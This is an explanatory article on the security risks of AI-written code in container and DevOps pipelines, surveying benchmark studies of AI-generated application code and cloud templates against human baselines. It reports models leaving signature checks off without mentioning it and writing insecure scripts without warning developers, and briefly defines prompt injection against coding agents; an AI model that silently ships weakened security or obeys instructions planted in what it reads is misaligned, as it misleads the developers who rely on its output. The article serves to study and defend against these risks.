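# Security risks of AI-generated code in container and DevOps pipelines

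## How code reaches production, and where AI now writes it

In DevOps, the people who write a program also automate its testing, release and operation. Text files define most of that automation. One file describes how to package the program, another specifies which tests to run and where to publish the result, and others set out the servers, networks and access rights the program gets. Engineers used to write these files by hand or copy them from an older project. AI models now increasingly write them, often in the same session as the program. A mistake in one of these files can open a system to attackers even when the program has no flaws.

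### One change, from prompt to running service

"Production" is the live system that real users depend on. An invented example shows what lies between a developer's prompt and production. A tool library lends drills and ladders to its members, and its web service is a few hundred lines of Python with a database of members and loans. A developer asks an AI model for a new feature that lets members upload a photo when they return a damaged tool. The service now needs a package that resizes images, a place to store the photos and permission to write there, so this seemingly small feature affects nearly every file used to build the service and deploy it to the cloud.

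The source code determines who may upload, which file types the service accepts and who can see a photo afterwards. It relies on dependencies, which are packages written by other people. An installer downloads them from a public package registry, and they run with the same rights as the service's own code. The developer's laptop probably already holds secrets (passwords, access tokens, private keys), such as the database password in a local settings file and perhaps a cloud key. Any program running under the developer's account, including an AI coding tool, can normally read them.

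The next file is the Dockerfile, the text recipe for packaging the service. It starts from a base image that somebody else made, adds system software, copies in the source code and sets the command that starts the program. It can also set the user account the program runs under. If neither the Dockerfile nor the base image specifies one, the program runs as root, the administrator account. The build may need its own credential, for example to download a private package. A carelessly written copy instruction can also copy the local settings file, including the password, into the image.

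A build tool follows the recipe to produce a container image. Docker's *What is an image?* defines an image as a standardized package of the files, binaries, libraries and configuration that a container needs, and an image can't be changed once it is created. A container is the isolated process that runs when a machine starts the image. Docker also explains that images consist of layers. If one build step adds a password file and a later step deletes it, the later step only adds a new layer, and the file stays readable in the earlier one.

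The finished image goes to a registry, a server that stores and distributes images, such as Docker Hub. The Fedora Project breaks an image's full address into registry, namespace, repository and tag (usually a version label), and shows that most of these parts are optional. The one word "fedora" leads to the same repository as the full address. The short form is convenient, but it leaves the choice of registry and version to defaults. Publishing an image requires a token. Anyone who obtains the tool library's token can publish a different image under the library's name, and anyone who can download the library's image can search it for leftover passwords.

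At the tool library, a pipeline carries out these steps automatically. The workflow file defines the pipeline, which runs the tests on each change, builds the image, pushes it to the registry and deploys it. The pipeline runs on a machine called a runner, which either GitHub or the organization provides. On the runner, the workflow needs the registry token, a credential for the cloud account and usually the GITHUB_TOKEN, which lets its steps act on the repository. A team can store pipeline secrets for the whole organization, a single repository, or one environment within a repository, such as production (GitHub, 2021). The choice matters because any user with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured there, according to GitHub's security guidance.

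Workflows also use ready-made steps, called actions, from other people's repositories. A compromised action can access every secret of the repository that uses it, and may be able to change the code there. GitHub's own runners are clean virtual machines that are deleted after each job. Self-hosted runners don't guarantee this, so hostile code from one job can stay on the machine and tamper with later ones.

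Kubernetes, the system that runs containers across many machines, reads the service's manifest to determine which image to start, how many copies to run and which network port to open. The manifest also sets whether the container can run as root, whether it can access the host machine's files, and which identity it uses with Kubernetes itself. The service needs its database password, so the manifest either points to a secret stored elsewhere or, insecurely, contains the password in plain text.

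The cloud template defines the infrastructure the service runs on, an approach called infrastructure as code (IaC). Here it is a file for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from written declarations. It declares the database, the network, the access rights and now a storage bucket for the photos, and a line or two determines whether that bucket is private. Although described last here, the template usually takes effect first, since the database has to exist before the service can use it. To apply the template, Terraform needs a credential that can create and delete resources across the cloud account, probably the most powerful secret in the chain. Terraform also records what it has created in a state file, where passwords can end up in readable form.

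### Why these files differ from application code

A flaw in the Python code usually does damage only when somebody finds the input that triggers it, but an infrastructure setting takes effect as soon as a tool applies the file. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, distinguish IaC from other code because applying a changed file may immediately expose part of the network, give somebody new access rights, or start expensive machines. If the template makes the bucket public, the photos become public as soon as the tool applies it.

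Because a pipeline holds credentials, an attacker who controls it can do more damage than one who breaks into the tool library's web service. A break-in exposes whatever the service can reach, which already harms the library's members, but control of the pipeline lets the attacker publish and deploy software in the service's name. If the organization also publishes packages, the damage spreads to everyone who installs them. Much of GitHub's advice therefore concerns limiting the credentials and permissions a workflow has. By default, the GITHUB_TOKEN should only be able to read the repository's contents, with further permissions granted to individual jobs that need them. For cloud access, GitHub recommends OpenID Connect, a protocol that lets a workflow prove its identity to the cloud provider and receive a short-lived token, so the organization doesn't have to store a permanent key in the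 repository's settings.

Developers mostly write functional tests, which check that the software does what it should, such as displaying a photo after a member uploads it. That test passes whether the storage bucket is private or public. Similarly, a container running as root serves the same pages as one without special rights, and a token with far too many permissions still publishes the image. Missing permissions cause errors but excess permissions don't, so a developer or AI model that keeps editing a file until the errors stop will tend to grant broader permissions and get no signal to narrow them. A test that tries to fetch a photo without logging in would catch the public bucket, but only if someone thinks to write it.

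The usual tests of AI models share this gap. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, point out that researchers mostly evaluate coding agents in isolated sandboxes against local tests, without the shared pipelines and review process of a real project. A high score on these tests is good evidence that a model can write the upload function, but much weaker evidence about the workflow that deploys it.

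### Completion, chat and coding agents

AI models write code in three main settings, which differ in how much of the code a person handles. In the first two, code completion and chat, the model only produces text. Code completion suggests the next few lines as the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores each suggestion. In a chat, the developer describes a need, and the model returns a block of code or a whole file, which the developer then copies into the project.

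A coding agent also edits files, runs commands, reads the results, tries again and submits the change. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) describes the usual sequence: the developer states the desired outcome in plain language, the agent drafts the change, and the draft becomes a normal pull request, which a human reviewer can accept, adjust or reject. For the tool library, a one-sentence request about photos of damaged tools may produce a single pull request with new Python code, a longer Dockerfile, an extra permission in the workflow and a new bucket in the template. The developer asked for the Python code and may not have thought about the rest. An agent also needs access to at least the project's files and a command line, and often to the network, so it may be able to reach the secrets on the machine where it runs.

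*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, run between May and July 2026 by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. On average, the developers said agents had fully written about 47% of the code they produced for work in the previous month. This figure is best read as "roughly half", because it comes from self-reports averaged from the midpoints of broad answer ranges, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to more than 100%. It also covers code of every kind, and the visible share in infrastructure files looks smaller. Barrak and colleagues found agent traces in 12.3% of the apparently human IaC pull requests that remained after they had removed automation bots.

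### Three routes to harm

In the simplest case, the AI model writes code or settings that work but leave the service more exposed than it needs to be, such as an upload function that doesn't check who is uploading, a database open to the whole internet, or a container with administrator rights. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Researchers had catalogued similar problems, including unrestricted network access and hard-coded secrets, in human-written infrastructure files well before agents wrote any.

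Secrets can also leak when the service itself works correctly, because a password may sit in the source code, an image layer or a pipeline log. GitHub's runners try to redact secrets in logs, but GitHub cautions that this largely depends on an exact match with the stored value, so they can miss a password that is inside a larger block of data or encoded differently. Deleting the exposed copy is not enough, because someone may already have the secret. The owner has to rotate it, which means replacing it with a new one and disabling the old one.

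The remaining route is a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code enters from outside through a package, base image or action that the project trusts. The tool library's own files may look ordinary throughout. GitHub advises developers to pin each action to its full commit hash, which identifies one exact version, because an attacker who takes over the action's repository can move a version tag to different code. Coding agents can also be attacked through plain text. An agent may read a bug report or web page while working and treat a sentence in it as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

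An attacker can combine these routes. For example, they can exploit a workflow with needlessly broad rights to steal the publishing token, then use it to send malicious code to everyone downstream.

### What a reviewer, a scanner and an approval each do

A reviewer reads the proposed change and judges whether it suits the service's purpose. The file alone can't show, for example, whether the tool library should make photos of broken ladders public. The reviewer also needs to understand that kind of file, and a good Python programmer may never have studied workflow permissions. Mozilla's *GitHub/Repository Security/GitHub Workflows & Actions* therefore requires workflow reviews from people who have "familiarized themselves with the security issues of workflows", and asks them to read any scripts the workflow runs as well as the workflow itself.

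A static scanner such as Checkov, Trivy or KICS compares files with a set of security rules without running them. If a rule covers public buckets, the scanner will flag one as reliably in the four-hundredth pull request as in the first, whereas a human reviewer may tire and miss it. But because the scanner works from patterns, it may flag a bucket that the team made public on purpose and pass a private one that the wrong department can read. Rules about settings also don't detect malicious code in a package with a harmless name.

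Merge approval is a separate gate, set in the repository's settings. With GitHub's CODEOWNERS feature, for example, the tool library could require a designated person's approval for every change to its workflow files. An authorized account can approve a change without anyone having read it, and the account need not belong to a person. GitHub lets organizations choose whether workflows may approve pull requests, and warns that allowing this could be a security risk if merges then happen without proper oversight.

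Approval also controls only the merge. Many pipelines run tests as soon as a pull request opens, so they execute the proposed code before anyone has approved it. On GitHub, a team can partly address this by naming required reviewers for an environment, so that a job cannot access the environment's secrets until one of them approves. This protection is incomplete on a self-hosted runner, because the machine itself may hold keys or data left by other jobs. GitHub advises almost never using self-hosted runners for public repositories, because any user can open a pull request and compromise the machine.

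## Security tests of AI-written application code since 2021

Researchers have tested AI-written application code, such as the tool library's Python service, for longer and more thoroughly than the files that package and deploy it. The earliest tests used models that few developers would use today, but some of the weaknesses have persisted through several generations.

### Copilot in 2021

GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a code completion tool, in June 2021. Its model had learned from public code on GitHub, including code with mistakes. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested how often Copilot repeated those mistakes. The researchers wrote 89 short, unfinished programs based on the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws that the US research organization MITRE maintains. Each program had a gap where a simple,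 working completion could introduce one particular flaw.

One program needed a function to remove an email address from a subscription database. A safe completion sends the address to the database separately from the command. An unsafe one pastes the address into the text of the command, so an attacker can enter their own database command instead of an address. This flaw is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to query databases.

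Pearce and colleagues had Copilot complete each program up to 25 times and discarded the completions that didn't compile, which left 1,689. They checked each completion for the one flaw its program was likely to elicit, mostly with CodeQL, GitHub's scanner for source code, and by hand where CodeQL couldn't judge it. About 40% of the completions contained that flaw. For the 54 programs that covered MITRE's list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, the rate was 44%, and it was higher in C (50%) than in Python (38%). The researchers would have missed any other flaws. They also didn't check whether the code did what the prompt asked, so a useless completion could count as safe.

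A smaller experiment in the same paper is probably more useful to developers now than the 40% figure. The researchers took a database program for which 6 of Copilot's 25 completions allowed SQL injection, and made small changes to the surrounding code. When they added another database function that was safe, none of the 18 completions had the flaw, but when the added function was unsafe, 17 of 18 had it. In another program, Copilot wrote passwords or other credentials directly into the code in 11 of 22 completions, but in only 1 of 22 when the file already loaded its database credentials from outside. Copilot tended to repeat the safe or unsafe practices already in the file.

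### Developers with and without an assistant

Developers can reject or repair bad suggestions, so researchers also need experiments with people. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 participants, mostly students, up to two hours for five security-related tasks. They randomly assigned 33 participants to work with an assistant running Codex, OpenAI's model for code, and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web. On four of the five tasks, participants with the assistant gave secure answers less often.

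| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a database entry (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |

The remaining task, formatting a number in C, gave mixed results. On the database task, 36% of the assisted group wrote code open to SQL injection, against 7% of the unassisted group, but that 7% was only one of 14 people. When Perry and colleagues combined all the tasks and adjusted for programming experience, student status and security classes, the estimate still associated the assistant with less secure code but fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

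Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found a much smaller effect. They asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C, and again gave a randomly chosen group access to a Codex model. The assisted students produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the unassisted students. Within the assisted group, 63% of the bugs came from code the students wrote themselves and 36% from suggestions they had accepted.

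The choice of task probably explains much of the difference. Sandoval's students mainly had to handle memory safely in C, where programmers make many mistakes even without AI help. Perry's participants had to pick a safe encryption library or recognize an attack on a database, and Codex often offered working code that used the wrong library or method. Perry and colleagues point out that their own C task was also inconclusive, and that Sandoval's team used a less powerful model with fixed settings. Sandoval's students also had two weeks and a set of functional tests, and saw suggestions as they typed, whereas Perry's participants queried the assistant in a separate window.

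Perry and colleagues also asked participants how secure they thought their answers were. On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than those without it, although their answers were often less secure. Participants with insecure answers also trusted the assistant more than those with secure answers. On the folder task, their average trust ratings were 4.0 and 1.5, respectively. Most of the secure answers (87%) differed substantially from the assistant's output, so the participants who gave them had usually done a lot of editing.

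Inexperience doesn't fully explain this overconfidence. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, setting up an encrypted connection and getting a user's permission to read their Gmail account. Each developer did one task with Copilot, which by then ran the newer GPT-4o model, and the other without AI. Copilot helped them produce working code but did not significantly improve its security. The researchers had told everyone that security would count, yet only two developers mentioned it in their prompts, and many didn't recognize that their finished code was insecure.

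### Larger tests in 2025 and 2026

Later tests mostly leave out the developer and compare many models on the same tasks. Veracode, which sells application security products, repeats such a test regularly. In its 2025 edition, more than 100 models worked through 80 coding tasks and introduced a security flaw in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average security pass rate of 56% across four rounds of testing, almost the same as the 55% Veracode had measured earlier.

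An average over more than 100 models may hide progress among the best ones. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 11 new models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 68% of the security tests, while six of the others scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode found almost no difference between large and small models, or between coding and general-purpose models.

In May 2026 the security consultancy IOActive published *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), which covered a wider range of tasks. Flood ran 730 prompts through 27 configurations, meaning models on their own or inside coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code. The prompts covered 27 programming and configuration languages, read like ordinary developer requests and never mentioned security. Automated detectors scored each of the 19,710 results as secure, partly secure or vulnerable. About a third were vulnerable,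 meaning they had no meaningful protection against the flaw in question. Flood gives this share as both 31.6% and 34.3%, and the average security score as 58.1%, 58.9% or 59.8%, so small differences between models in this study mean little.

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 57.2% and the much newer GPT-5.4 only 59.5%. But GPT-5.4 reached 78.7% when it ran inside Codex App, OpenAI's coding tool, and 83.8% with added security instructions. The software around a model can evidently matter more than several generations of model development. StarCoder2, a small open model, scored 62.8%, higher than GPT-5.4 without Codex App. This result is harder to believe because the detectors only look for flaws and don't check that the program works, so a weaker model may score well because it writes less code that could go wrong.

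Flood's prompts also included infrastructure files. Cloud and deployment code averaged 40.5%, about 20 points below the rest, and the detectors flagged 396 of 405 Dockerfiles. Flood did not run the detectors on human-written files, so these numbers alone can't show whether engineers do better.

### Security compared with functional correctness

To find out whether security has kept pace with function, researchers have to test both on the same program. *CWEval* (2025) introduced a benchmark with one set of tests that checks whether the program does its job and another that runs it with an input designed to trigger a particular flaw. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) used this benchmark in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* to follow seven families of models over three generations each. Their 32 models, the latest from August 2026, made 100 attempts at each of 119 tasks.

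Newer models wrote more secure code, but the share of working code often rose about as fast. The clearest example is Google's flagship models, where the share of attempts that produced working code rose from 69% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet the share that worked but were insecure barely changed and was 28% for the newer model. OpenAI made more progress, with its share of working but insecure code falling by about 20 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, had the lowest share among the newest flagships, at 13%, but did not improve on GPT-5.

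Upgrading to a newer model can also bring back old flaws or create new ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheaper version of GPT-5.6, was less secure than its predecessor GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined closely. In one task, code from older models searched a text for the exact words a user entered. Code from several newer flagship models treated those words as a regular expression, a notation for describing text patterns. This added pattern searching but let an attacker submit a pattern that keeps the server busy for a very long time.

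One simple weakness, log injection, remained close to its maximum in every family and generation. The insecure Python programs wrote a user's message into a log unchanged, with a line much like this:

```python
log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

If the message contains a line break, everything after it starts a new line in the log. A user can word that line like a genuine entry, and somebody who later investigates a break-in may believe it. The repair is to turn line breaks into visible characters first:

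```python
safe = msg.replace("\r", "\\r").replace("\n", "\\n")
log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {safe}\n")
```

For an ordinary one-line message both versions write exactly the same text, so a functional test passes either way.

Coding agents can run and correct their own programs, but in a recent test this rarely made the code secure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks built from 150 vulnerabilities in real or realistic projects. Each task was to rewrite the affected function, the whole file or a large part of the project from a description that covered only what the code should do. The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack on 25.1%, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

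One of the failures involved YAML, a text format that many programs and pipelines use for settings. An agent running the model Kimi-K3 had to write a Java service that imports uploaded YAML files. It wrote its own tests and fixed a bug with damaged archives. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The agent had used the YAML library's default loader, which lets an uploaded file choose what kinds of Java objects the program creates, and none of its own tests led it to replace that loader. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader for the same job.

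The agents did best on memory safety, where they succeeded on 34% of tasks, because careful code usually includes memory checks anyway. They succeeded on only 0.7% of tasks that required preventing a program from revealing information it should have withheld. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the code can't show who should see what.

The 25% figure is not an estimate for everyday programming, because Wu and colleagues favored vulnerabilities with long fixes in large, mostly public projects. In the 120 failed attempts they examined, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. This failure is less likely in a new program that is not in any model's training data.

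### Temperature and security prompts

Developers can easily influence the result by changing the model's settings or the wording of the request. One setting, temperature, controls how random the model's output is. Flood tested 20 models at five temperatures, and changing the temperature shifted a model's security score by about 3 percentage points at most. Repeated runs of one model at the same temperature typically differed by more than that (6.65 points on average), so much of the apparent effect may be chance.

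In 13.8% of the individual tests, the same model given the same prompt wrote fully protected code in one run and entirely unprotected code in another. A team that regenerates code therefore has to check it again, even if the previous version was safe.

Asking for secure code has had uneven effects. When Flood added "write secure code" to the prompts for nine models, seven scored lower and the two Claude models improved by 4 to 6 points. Longer prompts with examples of secure and insecure code worked better for OpenAI's models. *CWEval* had also found modest gains from security instructions, up to 9.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

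Newer agents seem to respond more strongly to requests for secure code. Wu and colleagues repeated their test with four agents after adding one sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of tasks for which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other agents gained 16 to 17 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The sentence hardly affected how often the code worked. It is worth adding to any request, but even the best agent failed to write working, secure code for more than half the tasks.

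More specific instructions can improve security further. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a system selected the security requirements relevant to each task and gave them to the model. The share of tasks that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%, but the share that passed both the security and the functional tests did not rise significantly. Much of the stricter code failed functional tests that assumed values the task had not stated. The experiment was small, with 59 tasks and one attempt at each, but it suggests that some of the code benchmarks count as insecure is insecure because the model was not given the security requirements.

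### Risky prompts, scanner errors and the missing human baseline

Nearly all of these tests use tasks where it is easy to introduce a security flaw. That is a sensible way to compare models, but a 44% failure rate on such tasks doesn't mean that 44% of all AI-written code is vulnerable, since much of a program doesn't handle passwords, files or untrusted input. Fu and colleagues, whose work Mousavi and colleagues summarize, studied more typical code by collecting AI-generated snippets from GitHub projects, and found security weaknesses in about 30% of them. A weakness also may not be exploitable, and the tool library's unprotected log, for example, matters little if nobody reads it.

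The detection method can change the result even more than the choice of tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a set of Copilot programs in which CodeQL found the targeted flaw in 18% and human inspectors found it in 74%. Scanners also raise false alarms, so they can overcount flaws as well as miss them. Tests that actually attack the running program give firmer evidence. Wu and colleagues found that a program could pass some existing security tests merely by including certain comments, so they had experts rewrite the tests. Even a good attack test covers only the attacks its writers thought of. None of these tests checks for package names that a model has invented and an attacker could register.

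It is also unclear whether people would do better. Flood, Wu and Santos de Moura gave their tasks only to AI. Asare and colleagues, again in Mousavi's summary, recreated situations in which human developers had introduced a vulnerability and found that Copilot repeated it in about 33% of cases. Because the researchers chose only cases where the humans had failed, the comparison leaves out those where a person wrote safe code and Copilot would not have. The experiments by Perry, Sandoval and Mousavi include people working without AI, but they are small and used models that are now old. There is therefore good evidence that current models often write application code that works but is insecure, and little evidence on whether professional developers do so less often. For cloud templates, researchers have a more direct comparison with engineers' own work.

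## Generated cloud templates compared with those engineers write

*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) tested AI-written cloud templates against human-written ones in a benchmark called GenIaC-SecBench. Relative to their size, the AI-written templates had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many security findings. The gap is probably real, but its size depends on how Shaw counted the contents of a file, what the prompts asked for, and which human-written files were used for comparison.

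### How GenIaC-SecBench works

The benchmark contains 100 descriptions of something to deploy. Sixty are simple tasks involving a single cloud service, and 40 describe larger systems with networks, access rights, databases and monitoring. Shaw gave each description to nine models from six companies, in 12 configurations because Claude Opus 4.6 ran in three reasoning modes and GPT-5 in two. The standing instruction was to act as a senior cloud engineer and write production-ready code, and it didn't mention security. This produced 1,196 files instead of 1,200, because four would have exceeded the model's maximum output. Most of the files (836) were Terraform, and the rest were Kubernetes manifests, Amazon CloudFormation templates or Microsoft ARM templates.

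Shaw compared the AI-written templates with 634 human-written ones from three public repositories, running the scanners Checkov, Trivy and KICS on both sets with the same settings. The scans produced 38,803 findings in the AI-written files.

These findings differ greatly in seriousness. Shaw's public dataset, *GenIaC SecBench*, includes network rules that open remote desktop access to anyone, but also storage buckets that don't send a notification when a file changes. Of the findings from Trivy and KICS, about 18% were graded critical or high, and half were low or informational. The free version of Checkov gives no grades. The scanners also overlap, so one open remote desktop port can be counted several times. As a result, the totals for both sets of files can exceed the number of separate flaws.

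### Vulnerability density and file size

A file that declares fifty resources gives a scanner more to flag than a file that declares two. Shaw therefore uses vulnerability density, which is the number of findings from all three scanners divided by the number of resources the file declares. A resource is one thing for the cloud provider to create, such as a database, a subnet or a bucket. The tool library's template could begin with a single resource:

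```hcl
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "photos" {
  bucket = "tool-library-photos"
}
```

Suppose the scanners report four findings for this file, such as missing access logs and no backup copy in a second region. Its density is 4 ÷ 1 = 4 findings per resource. An engineer then moves the same bucket into a larger file with seven network resources that the scanners don't flag. The density falls to 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, although the photos are no safer. If a person had written the first file and a model the second, the model would wrongly appear eight times as secure.

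The real data show the same effect. In the human-written files, density fell from 4.51 for files with one resource to 1.10 for files with twenty or more. The human-written files declared about 5 resources on average, while the AI-written ones declared about 3 for simple tasks and 50 for complex ones. Without an adjustment for the number of resources, the AI-written files for complex tasks look roughly as secure as the human-written files. Shaw instead grouped the files by number of resources and compared AI-written with human-written files only within each group.

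| Resources in the file | Density of AI-written files relative to human-written ones |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 times |
| 2 | 2.4 times |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 times |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 times |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 times |
| 20 or more | 1.4 times (not statistically significant) |

When Shaw combined the groups, every configuration had between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human density. The model's maker and price made little difference. Shaw concludes that switching models won't solve the problem, and that small files deserve more attention than they get because a reviewer can easily assume a five-line bucket definition is safe.

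Ranking the models by raw number of findings would have produced a very different order. Phi-3, a small open model, had the fewest findings because it wrote hardly any usable infrastructure, but it had the highest rate per resource in Shaw's statistical model. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most findings rated critical or high, mainly because it wrote the most code.

The ratio of 4.9 for the smallest files needs some caution. Human-written files with one resource averaged 4.51 findings, so the ratio implies about 22 findings on a single AI-written resource. Counting errors may partly explain this. Shaw warns that the program undercounted resources in CloudFormation and Kubernetes files, finding about one per file on average, and that this inflated their densities to 18.7 and 29.1. Many of these files would have been placed in the one-resource group and compared with human-written files that were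 mostly in other formats or counted correctly.

Terraform files don't have this counting problem. Without matching by size, the AI-written files averaged 4.60 findings per resource and the human-written files 2.75. The AI-written files were also about ten times as large on average, and larger files normally have fewer findings per resource. The models therefore likely did worse in Terraform too, but Shaw gives no size-matched ratio for Terraform alone, so the ratio there may not be 3.5.

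### Prompts that asked for insecure settings

By Shaw's count, 52 of the 100 prompts asked for an insecure setting, 33 asked for a protective one such as a private bucket, and 15 described only the function. One prompt asked for a server with a public address and an open port for remote login. A model that writes this is following instructions, so a scanner warning about it doesn't show what the model would have done if the prompt had not specified the setting. The insecure requests were concentrated among the simple tasks, where they accounted for 73% of the findings.

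The first version of the paper wrongly described all the prompts as purely functional. Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, found the mistake in the published data and classified the prompts independently. The two classifications agree on 75 of the 100 prompts and mostly differ on complex prompts that ask for both private and public components.

Shaw then recalculated the gap for each kind of prompt. For insecure requests, it was about 3.7 times under both classifications. For protective requests, it was 2.39 times under Shaw's classification and 3.38 under Chauhan's. For neutral prompts, which matter most for judging a model's habits, it was 4.01 and 2.50 times, but these figures came from only 149 and 103 files across 12 configurations. Shaw accepts that this is too little data to measure how models behave when the prompt doesn't mention security. But even with all the insecure requests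 removed, every configuration stayed at least 2.4 times above the human baseline, so those requests can't explain the whole gap.

### The choice of human files

The 634 human-written files are a weaker reference than they might seem, because they come from only three repositories and nobody wrote them for the benchmark's tasks. Many are teaching or reference examples, which may be tidier than ordinary company code or may leave out protections to stay short. Shaw doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger.

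Shaw suggests that models may have learned permissive settings from public code, and *TerraProbe* (2026) cites a survey that found needless administrator rights in 84.5% of the Terraform repositories it covered. But people wrote most of that code, so imitation alone would make generated templates about as permissive as those in the average public repository, not several times more so. If Shaw's explanation is right, the three chosen repositories are probably better than average, and a comparison with typical public templates would show a smaller gap.

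Only 27% to 35% of the files written by the larger commercial models passed a check of whether they followed the cloud provider's format. The rest would have needed repairs before deployment, and those repairs might also have strengthened or weakened the security settings.

A second comparison with human work found a much smaller difference. In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to install and configure Tomcat, a server for Java applications, using Ansible, which sets up software on existing machines. They compared the results with 119 human-written Ansible packages for the same server, so the tasks matched more closely than in Shaw's comparison. On a security scale from 0 to 1, the average of all 135 packages was 0.634. Fifteen of the 16 models scored below it, most by only 0.02 to 0.04. None of the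 models used Ansible's built-in encryption for passwords, and six left file permissions unset. Each model wrote only one package, so the ranking of models is unreliable, but the combined results suggest, as Shaw's do, that models write less secure code than engineers.

### Extended thinking

Several companies offer extended thinking, in which the model generates intermediate working before its answer. Shaw tested whether this helps by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the same tasks normally, with an added instruction to reason step by step, and with extended thinking switched on. On the simple tasks, extended thinking reduced vulnerability density by 13.2% compared with normal use. The step-by-step instruction reduced it by 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from chance. Extended thinking produced a similar reduction on the complex tasks, but there were too few of them to confirm it. At its high reasoning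 setting, GPT-5 had 10.2% fewer findings per resource on simple tasks, which was not statistically significant either.

A 13% reduction is small next to a gap of 3.5 times. It is also uncertain, because the differences between the three modes are no longer statistically significant when Shaw corrects for the large number of comparisons between configurations. The extended thinking runs also had to use a higher temperature. The model did little extended thinking, typically generating 29 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning for a simple task and 151 for a complex one, where the whole answer ran to more than 18,000. The experiment therefore can't show what a model would achieve if it thought at length about a template's security.

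### Asking for secure templates

Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, tested how LLMs respond when a developer requests something risky. They collected 341 insecure scripts from GitHub for Ansible and Puppet, another server configuration tool, then identified 89 recurring patterns and wrote a request for each. The requests led toward a weakness without identifying it as one, for example by asking for passwords to be protected with SHA-1, an outdated method. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a secure script in only 7% of cases. GPT-4o wrote an insecure script without warning the developer in 75% of cases, and Gemini did so in 56%.

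When the researchers added the word "secure" to the request, ChatGPT's share of secure scripts rose to 17% and Gemini's to 8%. The models also issued more warnings, and insecure scripts without a warning fell to 44% for ChatGPT and 34% for Gemini. In one request, the researchers supplied a file that had switched off signature checks for downloaded software and asked for "secure code" to start two services. ChatGPT left the checks off and didn't mention it. Like results from other tests built on risky prompts, the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary templates.

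When given clear instructions, the same models were better at finding weaknesses than at avoiding them. Asked generally to look at the code "from a security perspective", ChatGPT found the problem in 42% of the insecure GitHub scripts and Gemini in 51%. A prompt with step-by-step inspection instructions raised both rates to at least 67%. But it made both models worse at noticing needless administrator rights in Ansible code. Firouzi and colleagues saw this decline in both of their samples, although the samples contained only 21 cases of needless rights.

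More detailed requests have had much larger effects on newer models. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) gave seven models 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and private networks on Amazon's cloud. Each task came with either no security instructions, general advice such as encrypting data and blocking public access, or a detailed list of the rules that Checkov and Trivy would apply. A file passed Trivy if it had no findings of medium severity or above, and passed Checkov if it broke no rules.

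| Model | Files passing Trivy, no security instructions | General advice | Detailed rules | Files passing Checkov, detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 105 | 124 of 134 | 31 of 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 78 | 84 of 106 | 2 of 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 51 | 24 of 146 | 2 of 146 |

(The paper calls the first model Claude Opus 4, but the version it lists is 4.5.) For Claude and Gemini, most of the improvement came from a few lines of general advice, which developers can add to every request. GPT-5.4 did worse with the detailed rules than with the general advice. Vargas and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated files it wrote in response, with encrypted logs and cross-references that Trivy couldn't resolve. The four small open models in the test hardly improved.

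The low Checkov results are less alarming than they look, because the rules that files broke most often were about event notifications for storage buckets and copies in a second region. A small service may have good reasons to do without either, and leaving them out doesn't give an attacker access. The Trivy results are probably closer to what most people mean by a secure template, but the detailed prompt named the rules in advance, so these results partly measure whether a model can follow a list.

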